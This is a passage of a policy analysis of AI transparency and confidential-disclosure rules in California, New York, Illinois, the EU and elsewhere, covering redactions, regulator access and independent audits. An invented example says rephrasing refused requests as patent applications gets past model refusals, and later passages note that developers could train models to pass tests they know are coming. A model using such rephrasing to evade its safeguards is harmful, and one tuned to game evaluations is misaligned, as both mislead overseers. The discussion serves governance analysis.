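All four parts concern redactions, and a company can often avoid making one. The transparency report need only contain summaries, so the company can leave out a sensitive detail instead of redacting it, and then has no notice to give and no original to keep. The framework leaves less room for this because the company must publish the protocols it actually follows, but it too need only describe the company's "approaches". A cautious company may find it easier to write in general terms than to write precisely and justify redactions. The ban on misleading statements limits such omissions to some extent, since a summary that reported three reassuring tests and left out an alarming fourth would probably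 break it.

### An invented example

Suppose that an imaginary large developer has this passage in its internal framework:

> We class a model as high-risk for biology if it helps novices complete at least 40% of the stages in our weapon-making test. We keep such a model's weights on an isolated network that two employees must unlock together. Their keys are in safes at our Reno and Omaha offices, and we change them on the first Monday of each month. We test the model's refusals with 12,000 prompts, which we produce by having a second model rewrite every failed request as a patent application.

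The company could publish it like this:

> We class a model as high-risk for biology if it helps novices complete at least 40% of the stages in our weapon-making test. We keep such a model's weights on an isolated network that two employees must unlock together. *(Removed for cybersecurity: where we store the keys and when we change them, which would help someone plan a theft.)* We test the model's refusals with 12,000 prompts. *(Removed as a trade secret: how we produce the prompts, a method that competitors do not know and that lowers our testing costs.)*

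The 40% threshold stays in the published framework, because SB 53 requires the framework to cover thresholds and knowing the figure doesn't help anyone make a weapon. It is also hard to see what a rival would gain from the figure, though the company might say it is commercially valuable. If the sentence also named the stages at which novices usually fail, the company could cut those names on public safety grounds and leave the percentage, because a would-be attacker could use the names to work out where to seek help.

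The security passage needs less redaction than a cautious security team might want. The location of the safes and the monthly routine are useful to a thief. The requirement that two people act together is much less useful to a thief, and it lets readers judge whether the protection is serious. Removing the whole passage would therefore be hard to defend as necessary.

The prompt-writing method is a plausible trade secret if the company has kept it confidential and saves money by using it. Redacting it may also be justified on public safety grounds, since anyone who learned that the patent style gets past refusals could try it on a released model. The number of prompts reveals neither the method nor the weakness. If the method were common in the industry, the trade secret claim would fail, but a reader of the notice could not tell.

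### Can anyone demand the original?

SB 53 gives no one a right to see the unredacted text. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but the Act does not require developers to send it the unredacted versions of their frameworks or transparency reports. The public can't get these versions through a public records request if the state never had them.

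The attorney general is in a stronger position. A large developer that redacts too much could be penalized for failing to publish a "compliant document", and in a lawsuit the state could seek the original as evidence. The attorney general probably also has general investigative powers to obtain it. But those powers come from other law, and an official would need some reason to suspect a redaction before using them, which is hard to find because the best evidence that a redaction is unjustified is usually the redacted text itself.

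The duty to keep an unredacted copy seems designed for an inspection the Act doesn't provide for. The duty is also weakly backed by penalties. The penalty section covers missing or non-compliant publications, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework, but it doesn't mention a company that destroys its unredacted copy after two years.

New York's legislature originally went further. Its earlier version of the Act required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final text, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, repealed that version and replaced it with a redaction clause almost identical to California's.

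SB 53 also allows secrecy outside its redaction clause. The Act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If a federal agency bought a model on condition that the developer keep certain test results secret, the developer might therefore be exempt from publishing them, apparently without having to give notice. The New York and Illinois laws contain no such exception.

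### What differs in New York and Illinois

The three laws share most of their wording, including the ten framework topics, the contents of the transparency report, and the permitted grounds for redaction. The New York State Senate (2026) text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is Public Act 104-0538, differ from SB 53 on publication mainly in these ways:

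| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of publication duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for transparency reports, 1 January 2028 for frameworks |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | As in California |
| Form of the risk summaries | Not specified | Not specified | Machine-readable |
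| Right to see unredacted documents | None | None, unless the state adds one by rule | Auditors only, from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

New York's phrase "in detail" could matter because a company that covered a topic in two general sentences might satisfy California but not New York. A developer will probably write one framework for all three states, so the strictest wording may determine what readers everywhere see.

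In New York, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also add to the law by making rules. The Act allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including having developers send it their frameworks, but doesn't specify whether those would be the redacted or the full versions. If the office required the full versions, it would restore by regulation much of what the legislature took out. California's law gives no agency a comparable power over publication.

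Illinois requires machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims". These should make it easier to put companies' results side by side, which is slow when system cards can run to hundreds of pages. The results still won't be comparable if the companies ran different tests, and none of the three laws prescribes a common test.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. The auditors may read the unredacted documents, but the state has a right only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

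The Illinois law is also the easiest to displace. In all three states, officials can designate a federal law that a developer may follow instead. In California and New York this replaces only the incident-reporting rules, but in Illinois it can replace the whole Act. To be designated, the federal law must include equivalent incident reporting and independent audits, and address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. The conditions don't expressly require it to make developers publish anything. A future federal law with confidential audits might therefore end the publication duties in Illinois while leaving those in California and New York in place, unless Congress overrode them too.

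### Training data in California

None of these laws asks what a model learned from. California's AB 2013, the statute that xAI challenged in *xAI v. Bonta*, covers that separately, and it applies to developers of generative AI whatever their size or computing power. The developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets that includes:

1. their sources or owners;
2. how they serve the system's intended purpose;
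3. the number of data points, which may be a general range;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether they contain material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified them, and for what purpose;
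10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used them;
12. whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a machine generated.

Several of these require only a yes-or-no answer. Systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft are exempt, as are national security systems available only to a federal body.

AB 2013 has no redaction clause. SB 53 requires a fairly full document and then allows redactions, while AB 2013 protects secrets by requiring less disclosure. Companies therefore don't have to justify redactions, and readers don't have to judge them. But a developer with a real secret in one of the twelve items has no lawful way to mark it and leave it out, which is partly why xAI could make a constitutional argument. The law's vagueness can also protect companies that have no secret. AB 2013 doesn't specify how finely a developer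 must divide its sources, so one company might name its main datasets while another writes "publicly available web pages", and both could say that they had given a high-level summary.

### The European summary

The EU AI Act reduces providers' freedom to choose what they disclose about training data. Providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template the European Commission released in July 2025. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright owners and others with a legitimate interest exercise their rights. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market.

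The form begins with the provider, the model, the kinds of content and their approximate size. For text, the provider ticks one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is ten thousand times the bottom, so a rival learns almost nothing from that answer. Later parts cover user data, synthetic data, how the provider respected copyright owners' opt-outs, and how it removed illegal content.

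Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, with due regard for trade secrets. The template applies this by requiring more detail about some sources than others. A provider must name the large public datasets it used. For data it scraped from the web, it must describe its crawlers and when they collected the data, and list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content it took. Small and medium-sized companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For data it licensed from copyright owners, a provider need only confirm that it has licences and give the type of content, such as text or images. It may describe other private datasets in general terms if their existence isn't publicly known.

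Leaving out detail here is sensible if the reader is a copyright owner. A newspaper that sold its archive to a developer already knows about the sale, but one whose site the developer scraped may not know. The omission works less well for a reader worried about competition, because the form leaves deals such as exclusive licences unnamed.

The 10% rule favours large websites in a similar way. The biggest domains supply much of the text, so the list may cover most of what a model was trained on. But a novelist's small personal site will probably fall in the other 90%, and the novelist can't tell from the summary whether the developer copied it.

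## The case for confidential disclosure to governments

A regulator could ask a developer for the 90% of its domains that it did not publish, check whether a novelist's site is among them, and keep the list confidential. An official with a duty of secrecy can read material that is unsafe to publish, such as the transcript of a dangerous test or the plan for guarding model weights, and then check whether the published version is a fair summary.

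An agency can also compare companies. If five developers each publish a sentence saying they have strong protections against theft, readers learn little. An agency that asks all five the same detailed questions might discover that one of them lets a single employee unlock the model weights, and it can make that company fix the problem without revealing the weakness to potential thieves. The companies can't easily make this comparison themselves, because none of them wants to show its security plans to a rival.

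Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. An engineer who expects journalists and opposing lawyers to read a document will write it more guardedly. And an agency can do more about a reported problem than a member of the public can, since it can order changes or impose a fine.

The case for confidential disclosure depends on the government agency being competent, honest and able to keep secrets, which outsiders have few ways to check. The European Union has built the most detailed system for such disclosure.

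### Three readers, three levels of detail

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. In its transparency chapter, Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, provide a form on which a developer records facts about a model. Each item carries crosses showing whether it is meant for the AI Office, for national authorities or for downstream providers. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* often gives the three readers the same fact at different levels of precision:

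| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computation used in training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Length of training | Days, and days of chip use | A range | Nothing |
| Amount of data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
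| How the developer got and chose its data | Description | Description | Nothing |
| How the developer cleaned its data | Description | Description | Description |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | Nothing | Nothing | Description |

Most of these gradations are sensible. The AI Office needs a precise figure for computation because the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. A company that builds a chatbot on the model has no such need, and might be a competitor. The ranges also reveal little about the largest models, since the top band for parameters is "more than 1 trillion".

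The form's treatment of bias is less convincing. Developers describe their methods for detecting bias in the training data to the AI Office and national authorities, but not to downstream providers. The hospital with the chatbot would have good reason to want that description. It can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's limits, and a developer that has signed the Code should normally reply within 14 days. The developer can still protect its trade secrets.

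Developers must offer downstream providers their part of the form without waiting for a request. The AI Office has to request its part, giving a legal basis and a purpose, and may request only items that are strictly necessary for its work at the time. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. So the AI Office, which is entitled to the most detail, may have none of it until something prompts it to ask. Developers must keep old versions of the form for ten years after putting the model on the market, so the AI Office can at least still get the information if it asks late.

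Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, developers of models with systemic risk also give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. California has no equivalent right to the unredacted documents. A developer can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025, but it must then show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

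### The duty of confidence

Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep these documents secret. They must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code, as well as national security and the integrity of investigations.

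Article 78 also limits what officials collect. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers, must secure it against hackers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They may pass confidential information to regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate secrecy. They can still exchange information and issue warnings among themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 167* justifies the duty of confidentiality on the grounds that authorities in different countries will work together better if each can trust the others with what it shares.

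In *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025), the Maltese lawyer Gauci argues that Article 78 of the EU AI Act favours companies. He says regulators have to meet an undefined standard of strict necessity, while a company can obstruct them merely by calling something confidential. He would instead require the company to show what specific harm disclosure would cause. He also criticises the Act for not distinguishing public disclosure from confidential disclosure to a regulator.

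Gauci is right that "strictly necessary" is open to dispute, and a company with good lawyers could use the phrase to delay disclosure. But Article 78 places its duties on the officials who receive information. It doesn't let a company refuse a lawful request because the answer contains a trade secret, and a duty of confidence would be pointless if officials never received any secrets. Gauci's complaint about missing procedures was stronger when he made it in July 2025 than it is now.

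### Access to the model itself

The European Commission set out some of those procedures in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which covers how it tests general-purpose AI models and conducts proceedings that may lead to a fine. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

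To test a model, the Commission adopts a decision specifying the kind of access it wants and the deadline for providing it. It can ask for the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Access "may include but is not limited to" everything the developer's own employees have. The developer must also ensure that technical constraints don't seriously impede the work, so supplying a connection too slow for a proper test would presumably breach the rule.

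The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the examiners do. A developer that could read the examiners' questions would learn what worries them, and could train the model to give good answers to those questions before the next visit. But companies also use logs to catch intruders, and without them the developer may not notice that someone has stolen an examiner's password, or that an examiner has copied more than the job required. The Regulation limits this power to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, which should leave room for a compromise, such as having a third party hold the logs.

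The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, promise to keep what they see confidential, and maintain security procedures throughout the appointment. If an expert's security lapses, the Commission may end the appointment. The developer can object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

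A harder problem comes up when the Commission accuses a company of breaking the law. The company has a right to see the evidence, but the evidence may include secrets that belong to its competitors. The Regulation handles this in stages:

1. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. Before this, the company cannot see the file.
2. The company receives every document that the findings mention, with other people's secrets redacted.
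3. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the company names in advance, can read the Commission's file without redactions. They may not tell their client what is in it.
4. If those advisers think the company needs to see a further document to defend itself, they have a week to ask the Commission for a version without the secrets.

The Commission can require the advisers to read some documents at its offices, and in exceptional cases can withhold a document from them. They have no access to its internal papers. An adviser who takes a job with the company or another company in the same market within three years after the investigation must report the move and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

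This is awkward for the accused company, whose managers must rely on advisers who can't share everything they know, but it seems better than the alternatives. If the company's engineers could read the whole file, rivals that had answered the Commission's questions frankly would regret having done so. A company also can't keep a document secret just by marking it confidential, because the Commission may require it to justify the claim.

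### The first requests for information

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

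Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the Commission's questions to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Companies tend to publish general statements on these subjects, so the questions are a fair test of whether a regulator can get more detail.

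Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. She said some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, while others had not because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. If so, the Commission may have the same information about all these developers, but it got some of it through conversations, which outsiders can learn even less about than a formal letter. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose those that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored its informal questions.

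A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models is generally 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The public knows very little about how OpenAI and Anthropic answered the European Commission's questions. In October the Commission sent both companies further questions about that summer's security incidents. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Euronews report, says it did so after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers those incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A spokesperson later said that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies", and formal investigations could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU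 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Confidential disclosure has an advantage over publication because the AI Office could reject a company's voluntary account and demand a better one, while a dissatisfied reader of a system card can only complain. Only the Commission and the two companies know whether the Office received a better account.

### How US states protect what they receive

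Public-records laws in the United States let anyone request documents that a government agency holds. Without an exemption, a competitor could ask the state of California for a developer's confidential filings and might get them.

California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the state's Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, summaries that large developers file on the risks of using their models internally, and employees' reports of wrongdoing. The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The Office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

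The exemption covers entire incident reports, whereas a developer must justify each redaction in its published framework. Exempting whole reports simplifies the agency's work and probably encourages fuller reports, but it also withholds some harmless facts from the public.

In return, from January 2027 the Office must publish a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Only a handful of companies qualify as large frontier developers, so this will work less well than it does for hospitals or car crashes, where there are thousands of cases. If the report describes three incidents in any detail, people in the industry will guess whose they were, but readers would learn little from the number alone.

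New York may find secrecy easier to manage than most states, because its Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers and is used to handling their secrets.

### China's filing system

China collects more information from more companies than any of these laws require. Since March 2022, online services that recommend content and can influence public opinion have had to file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its use, and the company's own assessment of the algorithm's security. The Chinese system is tiered too, because the regulator puts a short description in a public registry but keeps the assessment to itself.

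Rules from August 2023 extended this to generative AI that is open to the public. In practice, a developer must pass a security assessment before launch. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the assessment includes sampling the training data and compiling a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials also question the models themselves, often on politically sensitive subjects. By the end of 2024, the regulator had listed 302 generative AI services. Officials who handle the filings must keep trade secrets confidential.

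China's experience counters the objection that companies will refuse to build products if they have to show a government how they work. Hundreds of services have filed, and the industry has not collapsed. But many of the risks in the standard concern political speech, and a confidential file about what a model will and won't say is as useful to a censor as to a safety inspector. A duty of secrecy protects the company from its competitors, but it does not stop the government from using the file to censor the public.

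### Testing by invitation

The United States and Britain began by asking developers to disclose voluntarily. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. In August 2024 its American counterpart, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The American institute did not publish the full terms. The two institutes then jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their results.

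Governments have found problems through these arrangements. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the American centre had discovered two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. Under certain conditions, an attacker who combined them with another technique could take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day of being told. A public bug hunt might also have found them, but attackers might then have learned of them before OpenAI did.

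A developer with a voluntary agreement can talk to government experts without worrying that every remark will become evidence in a case against it, which probably explains some of the candour. But the company also decides which version to hand over, how long the testers get, and whether to take part at all. In April 2024, *Politico* reported that most of the leading developers had not yet let the British institute test models before release, despite the promises the British government had reported the previous November. An agency that needs the companies to invite it back also has a reason not to offend them.

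The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill pending in Congress, would make disclosure to the government mandatory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over materials on request, potentially including code, training data and weights, and could not deploy a model without taking part. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The Department runs the national laboratories that look after nuclear weapons, so it has more experience than most agencies of keeping dangerous information secret. Even so, holding such valuable files in one place could make the programme a target for theft.

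### Bank examiners and audit inspectors

Governments have long relied on confidential inspection in other industries. In the United States, examiners can see a bank's internal records, and at the largest banks they work on site all year. They score each bank from 1 to 5 on matters such as capital, management and access to cash. The bank learns its score but generally may not publish it. The examiners' reports remain the government's property, even when the bank holds a copy.

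Bank supervisors keep their scores confidential mainly because publishing a bad one could itself make a bank fail, as depositors who read it might all withdraw their money at once. Publishing some information about AI is similarly dangerous. For example, revealing an unrepaired weakness in a developer's security helps someone exploit it. Much other information about AI doesn't carry this risk. If the public learned that a developer had skipped a safety test, the company might lose customers, but the law doesn't need to prevent that.

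Silicon Valley Bank is the usual example of how confidential supervision can fail. When it failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. A review led by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, concluded that examiners had been slow to see how serious the problems were and had not done enough to make the bank fix those they did identify. Outsiders couldn't complain that the supervisors were slow, because they didn't know about the findings. The Federal Reserve published the record only after the bank collapsed.

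The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002, inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control system secret, and publishes them only if the firm fails to address them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months.

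The rule gives the firm a strong incentive to fix the problem quickly, and the public eventually learns about firms that don't. The Board first used it against one of the four largest firms in October 2011, when it released criticisms of Deloitte from a report dated May 2008. The rule works slowly, and the Board alone decides whether a fix is good enough.

### Leaks

A regulator that holds many companies' secrets is an attractive target. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, which approves drugs for the EU, announced that hackers had broken into its systems. The following month, stolen documents about Covid-19 vaccines appeared online. The agency said the hackers had altered some of them in ways that could undermine trust in the vaccines. The companies had to submit the documents by law and could not protect them afterwards.

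A leak could be much worse in AI, because stolen weights could give a hostile government a dangerous model, while a stolen drug file may cost a company money. The obvious precaution is to let officials inspect the most sensitive material without taking a copy. The EU's rules allow this, since the Commission can test a model on the developer's own computers, and Article 78 requires it to delete any data it takes. The Commission could also commit never to hold weights. An official who has only read a security plan can still talk about it, but that is a much smaller danger than keeping a database of such plans.

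People also leak information. Around 2015 the audit firm KPMG began hiring staff from the Board that inspected it. One of them brought confidential information with him, and others passed on lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG staff then went back and improved the paperwork for those audits. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and cheating in staff exams. Despite the Board's strict secrecy rules, the information had reached the company with the most to gain from it.

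An AI developer that knew which tests were coming could train its model to pass them. The EU's three-year reporting rule for outside advisers addresses a related danger, but it doesn't cover the Commission's own staff, who have a lifelong duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaties. The rules on what jobs staff can take after they leave matter at least as much as this duty, because developers can offer high salaries.

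### Expertise and capture

The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), and is still building up its technical knowledge. A team that size can read many safety reports, but it would struggle to run in-depth tests on several developers' models at once, particularly when a new version arrives every few months.

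National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their main point of contact for supervising AI would be, although the deadline was in August 2025. The figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A developer may therefore fill in the national authorities' column of the form and find that in many countries nobody is ready to use it.

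A weak agency tends to depend on the companies' own accounts. In November 2026 three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, how much computation a developer used or how a model scored in a test. Without that capacity, confidential disclosure gives officials more information than the public gets, but the information isn't necessarily more accurate.

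Outside experts could fill the gap, which is why the Regulation provides for them. But most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer or would like to. Checking only the last 12 months of contracts leaves some of them eligible, but it also admits people who were on a developer's payroll the year before last. No look-back period will work well while the field is so small. Governments could enlarge the field by paying their own testers properly, and Britain has made some progress by hiring researchers from the leading companies into its institute.

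Capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without a job offer. An agency that spends all its time with a few companies may start to see things their way, and if the meetings are secret, no one else is there to object. A government can also have its own reasons to regulate lightly. The same *New York Times* article reported that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries didn't follow.

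### A public that can't judge the regulator

Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in autumn 2026 that enforcement of the AI Act was not at the level he would like. Voss may be right, but from outside, an AI Office that was pressing developers hard in private would look much like one that was doing nothing. Supporters of confidential disclosure can't use this as a defence, since outsiders can't see the Office's successes either.

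Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. An agency could publish the questions it sends without revealing any company's answers. It could also report how many requests it made, how many companies answered on time, how often it asked for more information, and how many evaluations it ran. Virkkunen gave some of this information in her interview, but only because a journalist asked. Legislators could also let a small committee, or an auditor with a security clearance, read the confidential files and report on whether the agency was doing its job, as several countries do for their intelligence services.

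The audit inspectors' rule would add pressure on the companies themselves. An AI regulator could tell a developer privately about a serious weakness and publish the criticism if the developer failed to fix it by a deadline. Twelve months would be too long, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days, and a similar deadline would be more useful here.

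The rule would need one change to be safe for AI, because it makes public the problems a firm has not fixed, and in computer security those are the ones attackers can use. The regulator would have to report that a named developer had left a serious weakness in the protection of its weights unrepaired for 90 days, without describing the weakness. Customers and legislators could act on that information, but thieves could also use it to choose which company to target first.

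## The case for independent auditors and vetted researchers

An accountant reads a company's invoices in confidence and publishes an opinion on whether its accounts are accurate, so shareholders don't have to read the invoices themselves. An AI auditor could do the same for a developer's safety claims. For example, it could read the developer's plan for guarding its model weights, check whether staff follow it, and publish the finding without revealing details that would help someone steal the weights.

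If independent auditors and vetted researchers examined the evidence, neither the public nor the state would have to hold the secrets, and an agency short of specialists wouldn't have to do the inspections itself. The public would also hear from someone who had seen the evidence, which rarely happens when a company files a confidential document with a regulator.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can't judge how far to trust a developer from its publications alone, because many of the relevant details are "legitimately confidential" and take expertise to interpret. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and products anyone can use, so readers can't tell exactly how a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. They also point out that companies routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors,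 potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms, so it would not be very unusual for AI developers to grant similar access.

Many of the paper's more than forty authors work at organisations that assess AI models, which would presumably get more work if developers had to hire auditors. This is a reason to look closely at who checks the auditors, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

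Audits also have drawbacks. The auditor is one more person who could leak the secrets, and a reader who learns only that a company "substantially complied" has to trust that the auditor looked in the right places. An audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see, and who learns the result.

### The Illinois audit

Section 10(d) of the Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's publication rules, which include the duties to follow the published framework and tell the truth about catastrophic risk.

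The developer chooses the auditor, and no state official has to approve the choice. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and show that it is competent, including by having employed or contracted with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably meet this test by bringing in a few specialists. Auditors have had little time to develop accepted standards for this work, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what a proper audit involves.

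Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, such as shares or another investment. The developer may pay for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the findings. The Act does not expressly bar an auditor from examining safeguards that it helped to design, or from assigning someone who worked for the developer last year. Instead, it requires the auditor to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest and explain how it manages them.

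The auditor is entitled to everything "reasonably necessary" for the job, including the unredacted versions of all the documents the company published under the Act. In return, the developer may require the auditor to:

- read the material on the developer's premises;
- limit note-taking and copying;
- leave all documents behind;
- keep what it learns confidential.

These restrictions make sense for a plan that would help someone steal the weights, but an auditor with no copies and few notes has little evidence to support a finding that the company disputes. The grounds for imposing restrictions are also broader than the grounds for redacting a published document, since they include "confidential business information" as well as trade secrets. An uncooperative developer could therefore restrict a lot of material.

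The report must state whether the company substantially complied with the rules. If the auditor found material deviations, the report must describe and explain them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have the power to act. To help readers judge the audit, the report must disclose who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods, and the nature of the information they reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

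The developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that fails to publish a framework.

Like SB 53, the Illinois Act sets no minimum safety standard. Auditors check a company against its own framework, so a company that promised little would pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare companies with industry best practice too, and to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company picked.

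### What Illinois officials may not learn

The developer must send the audit report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, but it may send the redacted version. If either asks for access to the report, the Act again lets the developer make the permitted redactions. The state may therefore see no more of the report than a member of the public who downloads it from the company's website.

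The invented developer from earlier has a framework that requires two employees to act together to unlock the network that holds its weights. Suppose an auditor discovers that one employee has had both keys since March and reports this as a material deviation. The company, which hasn't yet fixed the problem, removes the passage on cybersecurity grounds. Withholding it from the public is defensible, because thieves could read it too. But the attorney general, the only official who can penalise the company for breaking its framework, gets the same redacted copy.

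The company would still have to explain the redaction and avoid a misleading summary, so an attentive official might notice the gap in the section on deviations and ask about it. The auditor knows the answer but has no duty to notify the state, and the Act allows the company to bind the auditor to confidentiality.

The Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected that officials would sometimes get the full text. The state might obtain these documents in a lawsuit, or a company might volunteer them. Given that exemption, the public seems to gain little from denying officials a routine right to read the report. A narrow amendment could let them read it at the developer's offices, under the same restrictions as the auditor, so that the state would still hold no copy.

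The auditor checks whether a company's redactions were necessary, since the redaction rule is in the same section of the Act. However, the company redacts the audit report after the auditor has signed it, so nobody with a right to see the original reviews those redactions until the next annual audit. By then, the company may have hired a different auditing firm.

### California regulates the auditors

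On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires a frontier developer to hire one.

California's *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations". Companies, universities, nonprofits and individuals can apply. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria and decide how to suspend or remove organisations that fall short. At a minimum, it must consider whether applicants can assess AI risks, employ people with enough technical knowledge, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of control by the companies they assess. Designated organisations may charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the result.

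The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors have some reason to stop each other from getting easy treatment, but they also share an interest in undemanding standards. The bill had little opposition by the end. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records a vote of 67 to 6 in the Assembly, and no senator voted against the final version.

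State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, presents it as a major step. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he says it shows California taking the lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to do so. That seems overstated, since the law doesn't require any developer to undergo an assessment.

A developer might still want an audit for use in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company could use a good audit to argue that it took care, but a claimant could presumably use a bad one to argue that the company had been warned. Because of that risk, some company lawyers will advise a narrow audit, or none.

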